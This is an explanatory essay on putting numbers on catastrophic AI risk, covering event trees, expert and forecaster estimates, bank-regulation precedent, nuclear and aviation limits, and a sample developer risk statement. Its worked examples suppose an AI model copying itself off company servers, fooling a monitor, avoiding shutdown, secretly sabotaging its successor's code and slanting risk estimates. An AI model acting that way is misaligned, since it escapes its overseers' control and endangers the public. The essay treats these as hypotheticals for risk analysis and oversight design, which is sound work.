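An event tree starts with one event and maps what could happen next, with a probability for each branch. Suppose a developer uses a new model on its own code for a year and wants to know the chance that the model copies itself off the company's computers and then causes an irreversible catastrophe. The numbers in this example are invented.

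| Step | Chance, if the earlier steps have happened |
|---|---|
| The model makes a serious attempt to copy itself out | 2% |
| The company fails to stop the attempt | 5% |
| The copy keeps running elsewhere for months | 20% |
| The copy gains the means to cause a catastrophe | 10% |
| Governments and companies fail to stop it in time | 50% |

The probability of the whole sequence is 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000 a year.

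A fault tree works backwards from a failure to its causes, which helps in estimating the probability of a single step. The company fails to stop the attempt if its monitor misses it or its staff respond too slowly. If these two failures are independent and have chances of 3% and 2%, the chance of at least one is 0.03 + 0.02 − (0.03 × 0.02), or about 5%.

The developer has little evidence about how often the model would try to escape, or how well the monitor would work against a model that was trying to fool it. Suppose each of the first two figures could be ten times too high or too low. If the model has a 20% chance of trying and the company has a 50% chance of failing to stop it, the estimated risk rises to 1 in 1,000. If the figures are 0.2% and 0.5%, it falls to 1 in 10 million, which makes the range 10,000-fold. Under a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, the developer's risk would be a tenth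 of the limit on its original estimates and ten times the limit on the worst ones.

The steps may also share a cause, just as a single cause can make several safeguards fail. Jackson and colleagues note that most current risk models assume independence, even though AI abilities tend to improve together. Modelling the connections is laborious because the number of possible pairs grows quickly, from ten with five inputs to 45 with ten.

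Escape is also only one pathway, and a full estimate would include many others. Workshop participants suspected that many current methods give only a lower bound on the risk because they leave out so many scenarios.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a similar calculation for the whole world, which Hadshar quotes in a summary of AI forecasts. He put a 65% chance on it becoming possible and affordable by 2070 to build AI systems that plan strategically, and 80% on strong incentives to build them. He then put 40% on it being much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than superficially attractive ones that do, and 65% on some of those systems seeking power with very damaging results, such as $1 trillion of losses. Multiplied together, these give about 14%. A reader who changes the 40% to 4% and accepts the other estimates gets 1.4%. No record of past cases exists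 that could show which of them is right.

### Which dangers the models cover

The most detailed AI risk models come from SaferAI, a research organisation that wants developers to measure risk in numbers. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues explain how they estimate the yearly damage from one type of cyberattack. They multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt causes. They first calculate this for attackers without AI, using records of past attacks, and then ask how each figure would change if attackers had a model that could solve certain test tasks.

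*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to state espionage. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each figure, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. The experts then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and revised their answers privately, a procedure known as a Delphi study.

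This took so much work that the experts covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. It required up to 50 estimates from each expert, covering ten figures at five levels of AI ability. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts. To combine the answers, a computer repeatedly picked one expert, drew a value for each figure from that expert's range, and multiplied the values together.

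In the ransomware scenario, Claude's probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the two groups' estimates of how much AI increased the total risk could differ more than tenfold. A few extreme outcomes also pulled the average of the human experts' results above the middle half of the simulated outcomes. One expert's figure for attackers with AI was a third of the figure without it, apparently because the expert overlooked the starting value. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

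SaferAI designed its method to also cover loss of control, in which developers cannot stop an AI system's actions, but has applied it in depth only to cyberattacks. Jackson and colleagues point out that modellers of cyberattacks can use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the steps attackers take, but that no equivalent catalogue exists for loss of control.

Other methods have similar gaps. In earlier work, Jackson and colleagues proposed a Bayesian network, a diagram of connected variables in which new evidence about one changes the probabilities of others. Their network estimates whether an AI-assisted cyber threat has crossed a set level of risk, taking defences into account. Such networks quickly become unwieldy, because a yes-or-no variable that depends on ten others needs 1,024 probabilities. For biological weapons, Righetti and Halstead have estimated how much the risk of a deliberate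 epidemic would rise if AI enabled many more science students to make a virus as complex as influenza.

The framework in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) is broad enough to include loss of control. Assessors trace how an ability could lead to harm, then choose a likelihood band. Each band covers a wide range of odds, which reflects the uncertainty better than a precise figure would. But assessors still have to rely on their own judgment to choose the band.

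Most research on loss of control does not estimate its probability. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) classifies the causes to help engineers look for hazards. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) gives each AI model a score and tests whether the score predicts bad behaviour, such as pursuing a hidden objective, in contained experiments. Such a score could be a useful key risk indicator, but converting it into a probability of catastrophe would also require an estimate of how often such behaviour would lead to catastrophe.

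### Asking forecasters directly

Another approach is to ask people for the final probability. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, and 89 experts on various global dangers. They worked in teams for several months and could win money for persuasive arguments. For forecasts about distant years, the organisers rewarded them for predicting other participants' answers. Hadshar reports these median forecasts on AI.

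| Event caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| More than 10% of people die, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Human extinction, by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Human extinction, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The tournament's experts and superforecasters differed about eightfold in their estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100, and 200-fold for extinction by 2030. Differences in who took part may explain some of the gap. According to a comment on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* that quotes the full report, about 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

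The wording of a question can matter even more. When the institute asked members of the public to estimate the risk of extinction in odds instead of percentages, their estimates fell by a factor of about a million. Forecasters who are used to small probabilities are probably less easily swayed, but even a hundredth of that effect would change their estimates by a factor of 10,000.

For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters in May and June 2026 about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. By 2100 the figures were 2% and 10%. The estimate for 2030 is therefore more than twelve times as high in the rapid scenario, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental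 and physical tasks.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* seems much more alarming. In its Delphi study in late 2025, 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as before. But MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* explains that "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in damage, or a harm such as the collapse of democratic norms. The institute's panel also gave high estimates for smaller disasters. Its median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a 25% chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Together these imply roughly a 15% chance by 2031. The superforecasters' estimate for 2050 was higher, at 70%, so they are not simply less worried about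 AI than the experts.

AI researchers disagree at least as widely among themselves. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 of them estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, but the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a higher average, 50.5%, among people who chose to attend a Harvard discussion on the subject and were asked before it began.

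Individuals can be just as unsure. Members of the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) gave figures for AI ranging from 1% to 40% when they estimated the chances of events that might precede an existential catastrophe. One of them wrote, "I oscillate a bunch between 0.2% and 20%."

Language models agree much more closely. When 241 of them were asked the researchers' question, their average answer was 10.2%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Their agreement is weak evidence that 10% is right, because the models learned from much of the same writing. Jackson and colleagues also warn that using AI systems to estimate the danger from AI systems is circular, especially if future models have reasons to slant their answers.

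### Why discussion did not settle the matter

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, for eight weeks of reading and debate. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

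Lack of effort does not explain the disagreement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The two sides also gave similar chances, 90% and 88%, that AI would surpass humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median worried participant expected this in 2045.

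They also started from different assumptions. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The worried group thought more intelligent species tend to drive out less intelligent ones, as humans did with many large mammals. Such assumptions are hard to test with events in the next few years. The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change both sides' minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find AI systems with dangerous abilities such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap.

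Waiting will not help much either. Suppose someone in 2023 thought the two groups equally likely to be right. If the world reaches 2100 without a catastrophe, that person should raise their confidence in the sceptics only from 50% to 56%, because even the worried group put the chance of avoiding one at 80%. Researchers need many similar events to score forecasters properly, and waiting for a series of AI catastrophes would be unacceptable.

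Forecasters' short-term accuracy gives little help in choosing between their estimates of long-term risk. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Both groups had underestimated AI. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. This happened in July 2025. Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risk. The superforecasters' larger errors about AI are a reason to give their low estimates less weight, but those errors do not show how much higher the estimates should be.

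### How bank regulators gave up on modelling rare losses

Banks have already tried to calculate the probability of disasters for which they had little data, such as a huge fraud or a computer failure. These fall under operational risk, the risk of losses from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. Basel II, the international rules on bank capital that regulators agreed in 2004, let a bank choose among three ways of calculating how much capital to hold against such losses. The most sophisticated, the Advanced Measurement Approach, let the bank use its own model if its supervisor approved.

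The model had to cover 99.9% of possible years, so the bank needed enough capital to absorb a loss so large that it would expect a worse one only once in a thousand years. Ten years of records had about a 1% chance of including a year that bad, so the bank had to estimate the size of very large losses from smaller ones.

Suppose a bank loses more than €10 million in a single event about once a year. If losses ten times larger are ten times rarer, it should expect a loss above €10 billion once in a thousand years. If they are about 32 times rarer, it should expect a loss above only €1 billion that often. Over ten years, the bank would have an average of one loss above €100 million under the first assumption and about a third of a loss under the second, so its records could hardly show which was right. Mignola argued in *Uphill struggle* that meeting the 99.9% standard was not possible.

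According to the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Basel Committee, regulators deliberately let banks experiment in the hope that a new discipline would mature. Banks built very different models, and similar risks could lead to different capital requirements. In March 2016 the committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* proposed withdrawing the models. The committee said their complexity and lack of comparability had made capital calculations more variable and undermined confidence in banks' capital ratios.

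The final standard, which the committee adopted in December 2017, uses one formula for every bank. It first sets a capital requirement based on the size of the business, measured mainly from income and expenses. For a bank that scores €2 billion on this measure, the requirement is €270 million. The formula then adjusts this figure for the bank's average annual losses over the previous ten years. Average losses of €18 million leave the requirement unchanged, while €36 million raises it to about €335 million. National regulators may switch off this adjustment, so that two banks of the same size must hold the same capital even if one has lost far more to fraud.

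Mignola, Ugoccioni and Cope (2016) tested the original proposal for the simpler rule and found that it did not respond properly when a bank's risk changed. They also found that its results generally varied more between banks than those of models fitted to loss data, which undercut the committee's main argument. Critics in Risk.net's *Discarding the AMA could become a source of op risk* called the withdrawal a "tantrum-like reaction".

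Still, this is a discouraging precedent for AI. Banks had real losses to study, regulators who could inspect their models, and more than a decade to improve them. A developer that promised to keep the yearly chance of catastrophe below 1 in 100,000 would be estimating an event a hundred times rarer than the one the Basel standard required banks to estimate, with no past catastrophes to study. But when regulators lost faith in the banks' models, they kept requiring capital and tied it to figures that outsiders could check.

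### A rough number or an adjective?

SaferAI's *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* uses an imagined argument to explain why developers should turn their implicit limits into numbers. Two people disagree about whether a set of safeguards is adequate. One fears an attack that kills a million people. The other puts the chance at about 5% and finds that acceptable, because reducing it much further would be hard and holding back has risks too. Until someone mentions the 5%, they cannot tell whether they disagree about the odds or about how much risk is tolerable. Both could sign a policy that describes the risk with an adjective such as "low" and mean different things by it.

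Numerical predictions are also easier to prove wrong than verbal ones. If a model predicts that AI will increase cybercrime losses tenfold and they stay flat, its makers have to explain why. They could defend a prediction of a "significant" increase after almost any result. SaferAI adds that early estimates of nuclear accidents were poor, but publishing them invited criticism that improved both the estimates and the reactors.

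Nuclear power is an imperfect comparison because engineers could test a reactor's parts separately and list most of the ways they might fail, while a general-purpose AI system can fail in ways nobody has listed. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop worried that adding detail to a model with poor data creates a "false sense of accuracy". A developer under commercial pressure could also adjust a few inputs until the estimated risk fell below its limit, much as Silicon Valley Bank did with its assumptions about depositors.

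The case for numbers is stronger if the developer publishes each estimate's inputs and full range. Outsiders can then see that an estimate of 1 in 100,000 depends on, say, a 2% chance that the model tries to escape, and can dispute that 2%. A single figure without its range is worse than a description such as "low", because readers will assume someone measured it.

### What a very wide range can settle

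With a range of estimates, a developer can proceed if even the pessimistic estimate is below the limit, and should stop if even the optimistic one is above it. The event tree's range of 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000 isn't enough to decide whether to go ahead if the limit lies within it.

Forecasts have the same problem. The superforecasters' 2022 estimate of the risk of extinction by 2030, spread evenly over eight years, comes to about 1 in 8 million a year, and the experts' comes to about 1 in 40,000. If the limit for the whole industry were 1 in 100,000 a year, the companies would be well within it by the superforecasters' estimate and over it by the experts', so whoever chose the forecasters would in effect decide whether the companies could continue.

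A wide range is more useful for choosing between safeguards. In the event tree, cutting the company's failure rate from 5% to 1% divides the total risk by five, whether the model's chance of trying to escape is 0.2% or 20%. Cutting the failure rate of the outside world's response from 50% to 40% reduces the risk by only a fifth. If the two cost the same, the company should improve its monitoring first. Jackson and colleagues likewise argue that models can produce very different estimates of total damage and still usefully identify the same measures as reducing it most.

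The tree also shows what to investigate. Most of the range in its estimate comes from how often the model would try to escape and how often the monitor would fail. Better evidence on either would narrow that range more than a refined estimate of how long a copy could survive elsewhere.

Even low estimates can justify spending on safety. The superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 amounts to an expected loss of about 30 million lives at today's population. When the tournament's organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential catastrophes, superforecasters and experts both gave the largest share to AI.

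## What would a quantified limit on catastrophic AI risk look like, and who should set it?

A figure such as 1 in 100,000 works as a limit only once someone specifies which harms it covers and over what period. Koessler and colleagues note that a twelve-month period would fit a company's planning but would leave out a biological weapon that takes terrorists three years to build with a model's help. The limit must also specify a geographic area, which for AI is probably the whole world, and which causes of harm count. For example, a company might count attacks in which criminals use its model, but not the harm to workers whose jobs the model replaces.

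These choices affect how strict the limit is. US regulators used to limit the risk from each of three dangers in a rocket launch (explosive debris, toxic gas and blast) to 30 in a million. In 2016 they switched to a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The total allowed risk rose only from 90 to 100 in a million, but a launch company could now accept more risk from debris if it reduced the risk from gas.

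### From a limit to a decision

Koessler and colleagues would use risk limits mainly to set capability thresholds. In their method, a company states a limit on the risk of a particular harm, maps the ways a model could cause that harm, and estimates how capable a model could become before the risk exceeded the limit. That level of capability becomes the threshold.

A common limit would also let the company compare its thresholds. It might find that its threshold for biological weapons allows ten times as many expected deaths as its threshold for cyberattacks, and spend more on biological safeguards. Without a limit, companies tend to ask whether an ability could lead to disaster and ignore how likely that is, so their thresholds can be too strict or too lax.

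The company could also compare its latest risk estimate directly with the limit, without treating the result as decisive. Exceeding the limit might oblige the company to tell its board or regulator, who could have a veto, or to run deeper tests with outside experts. The company could keep a threshold that is too lax by its own estimates if the ability brings large benefits or there is good reason to distrust the estimates. This flexibility is sensible while estimates can vary ten-thousandfold, but it is also the design's weak point, because staff at JPMorgan and Credit Suisse also had reasons to distrust their figures when they were over their limits.

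Campos and colleagues propose a stricter rule, under which a developer must stop development if it can't make its safeguards as strong as its risk limit and its model's abilities require, and may resume only when it can. Where nobody can put a figure on the damage, the limit can pair a scenario with a probability, such as a 10% chance a year that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Campos and colleagues worry that without a stated limit, risk will rise with each new model as safeguards fall further behind. They want developers to do most of this work before training, by predicting a model's abilities from its size and preparing the safeguards.

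This design leaves less to argue about after a breach, but it relies more on the risk model. If that model understates the risk tenfold, a company can meet every target and still be far over its limit.

Some experts would not yet use numbers for misalignment. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting at Oxford that favoured numerical limits for well-understood risks such as cyberattacks. Where the margin of error is unacceptably large, the paper recommends tiers based on scenarios. The top tier is the full catastrophe, and the lower tiers are partial versions of it. A model that broke out of a test environment and did little damage might fall in a middle tier, which would trigger safeguards the company had chosen in advance. Tiers are easier to apply than a probability, but nobody can add them up across companies to find the total risk.

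### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

Other industries have used numerical limits for decades. The table draws on Koessler and colleagues and on Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, which compares four regulated industries with AI.

| Industry | Event | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in 1 billion per flight hour |
| US nuclear power | Damage to the reactor core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor a year |
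| French nuclear power | Damage to the reactor core | 1 in 100,000 per reactor a year |
| US nuclear power | A large release of radioactivity | 1 in 1 million per reactor a year |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant a year, broadly acceptable below 1 in 1 million |
| Dutch nuclear power | An accident that kills 10 people | 1 in 100,000 a year |
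| Dutch nuclear power | An accident that kills 1,000 people | 1 in 1 billion a year |

If the risk falls between the two British figures, the operator must make it "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The operator must keep the risk below the upper figure whatever the cost.

Under the Dutch limit, the highest acceptable probability of an accident that kills 10 × N people is 1 in 100,000 divided by N². An accident with ten times as many deaths must therefore be a hundred times rarer. A rule that treated every expected death alike would require it to be only ten times rarer, so the Dutch rule gives extra weight to large disasters.

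Regulators seldom calculated such numbers from first principles. Most seem to have copied them from other industries or countries, which is probably why a 1 in a million yearly chance of death for any one person appears so often. Some looked at the risks people already accept, for instance by driving. The US nuclear regulator compared nuclear reactors with coal, the main rival source of electricity. Shipping regulators attempted a cost-benefit analysis. They used airlines' revenues to estimate the benefit aviation provides for each death it causes, then applied the same ratio to ships.

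Existing limits on the risk of deadly accidents vary widely. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, British rules on transporting dangerous substances treat a yearly chance above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable. The Swiss limit for accidents of that size in tunnels and fixed installations is 1 in a billion, 100,000 times stricter. AI developers therefore have no standard figure to copy, even for disasters much smaller than the ones that worry them most.

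### Figures for the end of the world

In the 1940s, scientists at Los Alamos checked whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, reportedly said later that he would have cancelled the tests if the chance had been greater than three in a million. Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found no probability in the original analysis, which argued that the reaction could not happen. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, thought Compton had made the number up and that it was far too high.

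The question returned around 2000, when some people feared that a new particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, might create a kind of matter that would consume the Earth. According to theory, this was impossible. As extra reassurance, one group of physicists used astronomical evidence to show that the chance was below 1 in 50 million over ten years, and called this safe. Kent multiplied the figure by the world's population of 6 billion, which gives up to 120 expected deaths. He argued that no government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people.

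He then calculated a limit consistent with British rules on radioactive waste. Those rules capped the risk of killing a small group, which he took to be five people, at about 1 in a million a year. Killing 6 billion people would be about a billion times worse, so the limit should be about a billion times lower, at 1 in 10^15 a year. If humanity could otherwise survive for another billion years, the catastrophe would also prevent some 10^17 future lives, and the limit would fall to about 1 in 10^22 a year.

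The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed a looser figure for AI. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he reasons that if people accept a 1 in 10 million chance of a nuclear meltdown a year, they should accept a chance of extinction somewhere between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. His meltdown figure is much stricter than the American limit on core damage. But he lowers it only by a factor of 10 to 100 for extinction, which is lenient because extinction is far more than a hundred times worse than a meltdown.

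Compton's limit is hundreds of times looser than Russell's, and Russell's is at least ten trillion times looser than Kent's strictest. The differences come mostly from moral choices, such as whether to count people who do not yet exist. Some critics of such strict limits argue that an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural ones. Kent puts the chance of a 10-kilometre asteroid hitting the Earth at about 1 in 100 million a year, the same as Russell's looser figure. But unlike the asteroid risk, a risk from AI would result from human choices, and it would add to the natural risks.

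### A sample statement

Suppose a legislature decides that society will tolerate a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an AI catastrophe from all developers combined. This round number keeps the arithmetic simple, but it is a lax limit. It amounts to a 1% chance over a century and is 10,000 times Russell's looser figure.

If five developers receive equal shares, each may contribute 1 in 50,000. If each then divides its share equally among four threats (biological weapons, other weapons, cyberattacks and misalignment), misalignment gets 1 in 200,000. One developer's statement might read:

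> The board accepts a chance of no more than 1 in 50,000 a year that our models will cause or materially contribute to a catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe from misalignment may be no more than 1 in 200,000 a year. A catastrophe is an incident that kills more than a million people or permanently ends human control over important decisions. The limits cover training, internal use and release, and apply to the risk that remains after safeguards. We are within a limit only if our pessimistic estimate is below it. The chief executive is accountable for keeping us within the limits. Only the board may propose a change, and it must publish its reasons and obtain the regulator's approval before we rely on the new figure.

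Adding up the shares is slightly cautious, because the chance of at least one catastrophe can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. But the shares don't cover harm that two companies' systems might cause together and neither would cause alone, or dangers that no one has thought of. Each developer could reserve a fifth share for unknown dangers, which would cut the other four to 1 in 250,000 each. If a sixth developer entered the market, the original five would each have to reduce their total share to 1 in 60,000.

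*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes a similar budget for a single AI system, divided among its data, hardware and model. The operator must act when any part exceeds its share, even if the total is still within budget. In the sample statement, the same rule would stop the developer from using unused allowance for cyberattack risk to justify more misalignment risk.

The developer now needs to turn 1 in 200,000 into something its staff can check. In the event tree from the previous section, a model's escape led to catastrophe with a probability of 1 in 100,000 a year, twice the limit. Halving the company's chance of failing to stop an attempt, from 5% to 2.5%, would be enough on those figures. But the statement requires a pessimistic estimate, and the developer thought the model's chance of trying to escape could be as high as 20%. If so, the company can afford to fail only 0.25% of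 the time:

0.2 × 0.0025 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.000005, or 1 in 200,000.

The developer can test this figure by staging escape attempts. If 1,200 attempts all fail, the rule of three puts the escape rate below about 0.25% with 95% confidence, provided the attempts are independent and resemble what a real model would do. The developer could then set triggers such as these, which use invented percentages.

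| What the developer measures | Amber trigger | Red trigger |
|---|---|---|
| How often the model can copy itself out of a simulated company network | 20% of exercises: start the 1,200 staged attempts | 50% of exercises: stop training and use until the safeguards pass |
| Staged attempts that get past the safeguards | A major change to the model or safeguards: repeat the tests before wider use | One success in 1,200: cut off the model's access to the internet and company code |
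| Real attempts by the model to get around restrictions | One blocked attempt: tell the chief executive within a day | One successful attempt: stop all copies and tell the board and regulator |

The first row is a key risk indicator, and the second is a key control indicator. The third checks whether the assumptions behind both still hold. A single success among the staged attempts triggers a stop, because it raises the highest plausible failure rate to about 0.4%. A restart would require a repair, a new set of tests and outside approval.

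These triggers are much easier to enforce than the limit, but they control only part of the risk. If an escaped copy had a 60% chance of surviving for months instead of 20%, the risk from escape would triple, but nothing in the table would change. Escape also takes up the whole misalignment share. A model could cause a catastrophe in other ways, such as by secretly sabotaging its successor's code, so a real statement would have to reserve part of the share for those and set an even lower target for escape.

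### Total risk or added risk?

The sample limit is absolute, meaning it covers all the catastrophic risk from a company's models, whatever other companies do. According to Ziosi and colleagues, AI developers increasingly use marginal risk instead.

Marginal risk is a sound measure for misuse, because withholding help that criminals can already get easily elsewhere protects hardly anyone. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which deals with models that anyone can download, makes this argument and proposes lighter checks for models well behind the frontier. Koessler and colleagues also prefer marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger, provided that the company states the increase in absolute terms. Absolute terms matter because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

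The difficulty is choosing what to compare the model with. Developers use human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own last model or a competitor's. If each new model may be 10% more dangerous than the most dangerous one already available, ten releases could multiply the risk by about 2.6 while each stays within the limit. Ziosi and colleagues compare this to slowly boiling a frog, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope". Companies might even compare their models with ones they expect competitors to release, and each could then behave recklessly because it expected the others to.

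Marginal risk makes even less sense for misalignment, which has no earlier rate to serve as a baseline. Each company's dangerous system also adds a separate chance of catastrophe, so the fifth developer in the example can't excuse its 1 in 50,000 risk by pointing out that four others already exist.

Each of the five developers can argue that if it stopped, a less careful rival would take its place. This could be true of one company, but together they produce the whole risk. The best arrangement is probably an absolute limit for the industry, with marginal risk used only to measure misuse against a fixed baseline, such as what attackers could do before frontier models existed.

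### Choosing a risk for other people

The sample statement starts with a legislature because a company's board has no obvious right to choose the first number. When a bank's board accepts a risk to the bank's capital, the first losses fall on shareholders, who knew they could lose money when they bought the shares. Depositors and taxpayers may suffer too, but the law protects them through minimum capital requirements and deposit insurance, and the board must set its risk appetite within those rules. An AI developer that accepts a 1 in 50,000 chance of catastrophe is choosing for 8 billion people, most of whom have no stake in the company and no say in its decision.

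Many people object to this. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who was leaving Anthropic, accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views. Fortune (2026) reports that Russell has made the same accusation.

A ban on imposing any risk of death without consent would stop airliners from flying over houses. Most people accept this small risk because they benefit from aviation and because a government they can vote out sets the safety rules. The lack of consent is therefore a stronger argument against letting companies choose the limit than against accepting any risk. It still calls for a stricter limit for AI than for aviation, because an airline can compensate the families of people its plane kills on the ground, while the worst AI catastrophes might leave nobody alive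 to give or receive compensation.

Knowing their own systems best is not enough to qualify companies to set the limit, though it is the main argument for letting them do so. In the collider dispute, for example, physicists wrote in the first version of another safety paper that even a bound as weak as 1 in 10,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth left "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew the remark after Kent criticised it. They had every reason to be careful, since they would have died with everyone else, but they were experts in physics, not in deciding what risks the public should bear. AI executives would also profit from a lax limit. Kent wants limits agreed before anyone proposes a particular experiment, after a debate that includes experts with no stake in it.

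According to Behrens and Özcan, government agencies commonly decide what risk is acceptable in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, and companies must prove they meet the standard. NDTV reported that Russell wants governments to do the same for AI by setting acceptable levels of risk "for each type of consequence". A regulator has less reason than a company to ignore harm to outsiders. It may also have intelligence about terrorists and hackers that developers lack, though it would need many more technical experts to check companies' estimates.

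However, a regulator's officials are not elected either, and how many lives to risk for what benefit is a political question. A legislature has the best claim to answer it, but can't revise a statute for every new model. The legislature could limit the total risk and decide which harms and benefits count, and the regulator could divide that total among developers and check their calculations. The regulator could also consult the public, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission did before setting its safety goals. Each developer could then choose a stricter limit for itself, as a bank can hold more capital than the law requires.

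Even if a national government set the limit, most of the people at risk would have no say in it. If the United States chose it, someone in Nigeria would face the same danger without a vote. In nuclear power, an international agency publishes standards and each country chooses its own figures, so France's limit on the risk of core damage can be ten times stricter than the United States'. This works tolerably well because most of the harm from a reactor accident falls near the reactor. An AI catastrophe could spread everywhere, so unless governments agreed on a common limit, the country with the loosest one would set the risk for all the others.

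Governments have often waited for a disaster before acting. The United States introduced safety rules for its federal dams in 1978, after several had failed, including the Teton Dam in 1976. To avoid such a delay, Koessler et al. and Campos et al. both want companies to set their own limits until regulators do. Campos et al. add that companies should consult the public and justify any large departure from the standards of other industries. A limit a company chose for itself would have little legitimacy, but people could at least see it and object to it.

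### How much should benefits count?

Koessler and colleagues say that whoever defines a limit should always consider benefits. It is better to consider them at that stage than when a finished model is waiting for approval.

The acceptable risk depends heavily on whose lives count. Suppose AI would save a million lives a year through better medicine. If only the 8 billion people alive today matter, saving those lives would offset a 1 in 8,000 chance each year of killing everyone. If Kent's 10^17 future lives matter equally, it would offset a yearly chance of only 1 in 100 billion. And if safer systems could deliver the same medicine five years later, the benefit of going ahead now is only the lives saved during those five years.

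The shipping regulators' method would not solve this, since a company's revenue is a poor measure of a scientific discovery's value. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis badly suited to decisions when uncertainty is high and many of the harms are hard to value. The British nuclear bands are more practical. A legislature could set one level of risk that no benefit can justify and a much lower one that needs no special justification. Between the two, developers would have to show that their model's benefits outweigh its risk and that they have taken every reasonable precaution.

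### Keeping the estimates honest

Koessler and colleagues suggest countering the temptation to produce low estimates by using more assessors, including outsiders, and giving each only one part of the problem. One assessor might estimate how much a model helps with planning a biological attack, another how much it helps with obtaining the organism, and a third how much it helps with releasing it. None of them could easily adjust an answer to bring the total under the limit. A manager who sees all the answers still could, so the regulator should receive the assessors' original answers and, for the largest risks, make its own estimate.

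Another remedy is to count uncertainty against the developer. Banerjee and Raju would require a high probability that the risk is within budget, not just a best guess. Kent similarly argues that people who know only that a risk is below some bound should ask whether they would go ahead if it were at the bound. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a safety margin to allow for errors in testing, safeguards that fail and models that improve after assessment. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often leave this margin out.

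The sample statement applies the same principle by using the pessimistic estimate. A developer that does not know whether its model has a 2% or a 20% chance of trying to escape must plan for 20%, and can relax its safeguards only if it finds good evidence for a lower figure. A dishonest developer would therefore overstate its certainty, for example by claiming that the chance could not exceed 5%, rather than lower its best guess. Outside assessors can challenge such a claim more easily than a best guess, because they only need to show that a higher figure is plausible.

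## How much risk do frontier developers say they accept?

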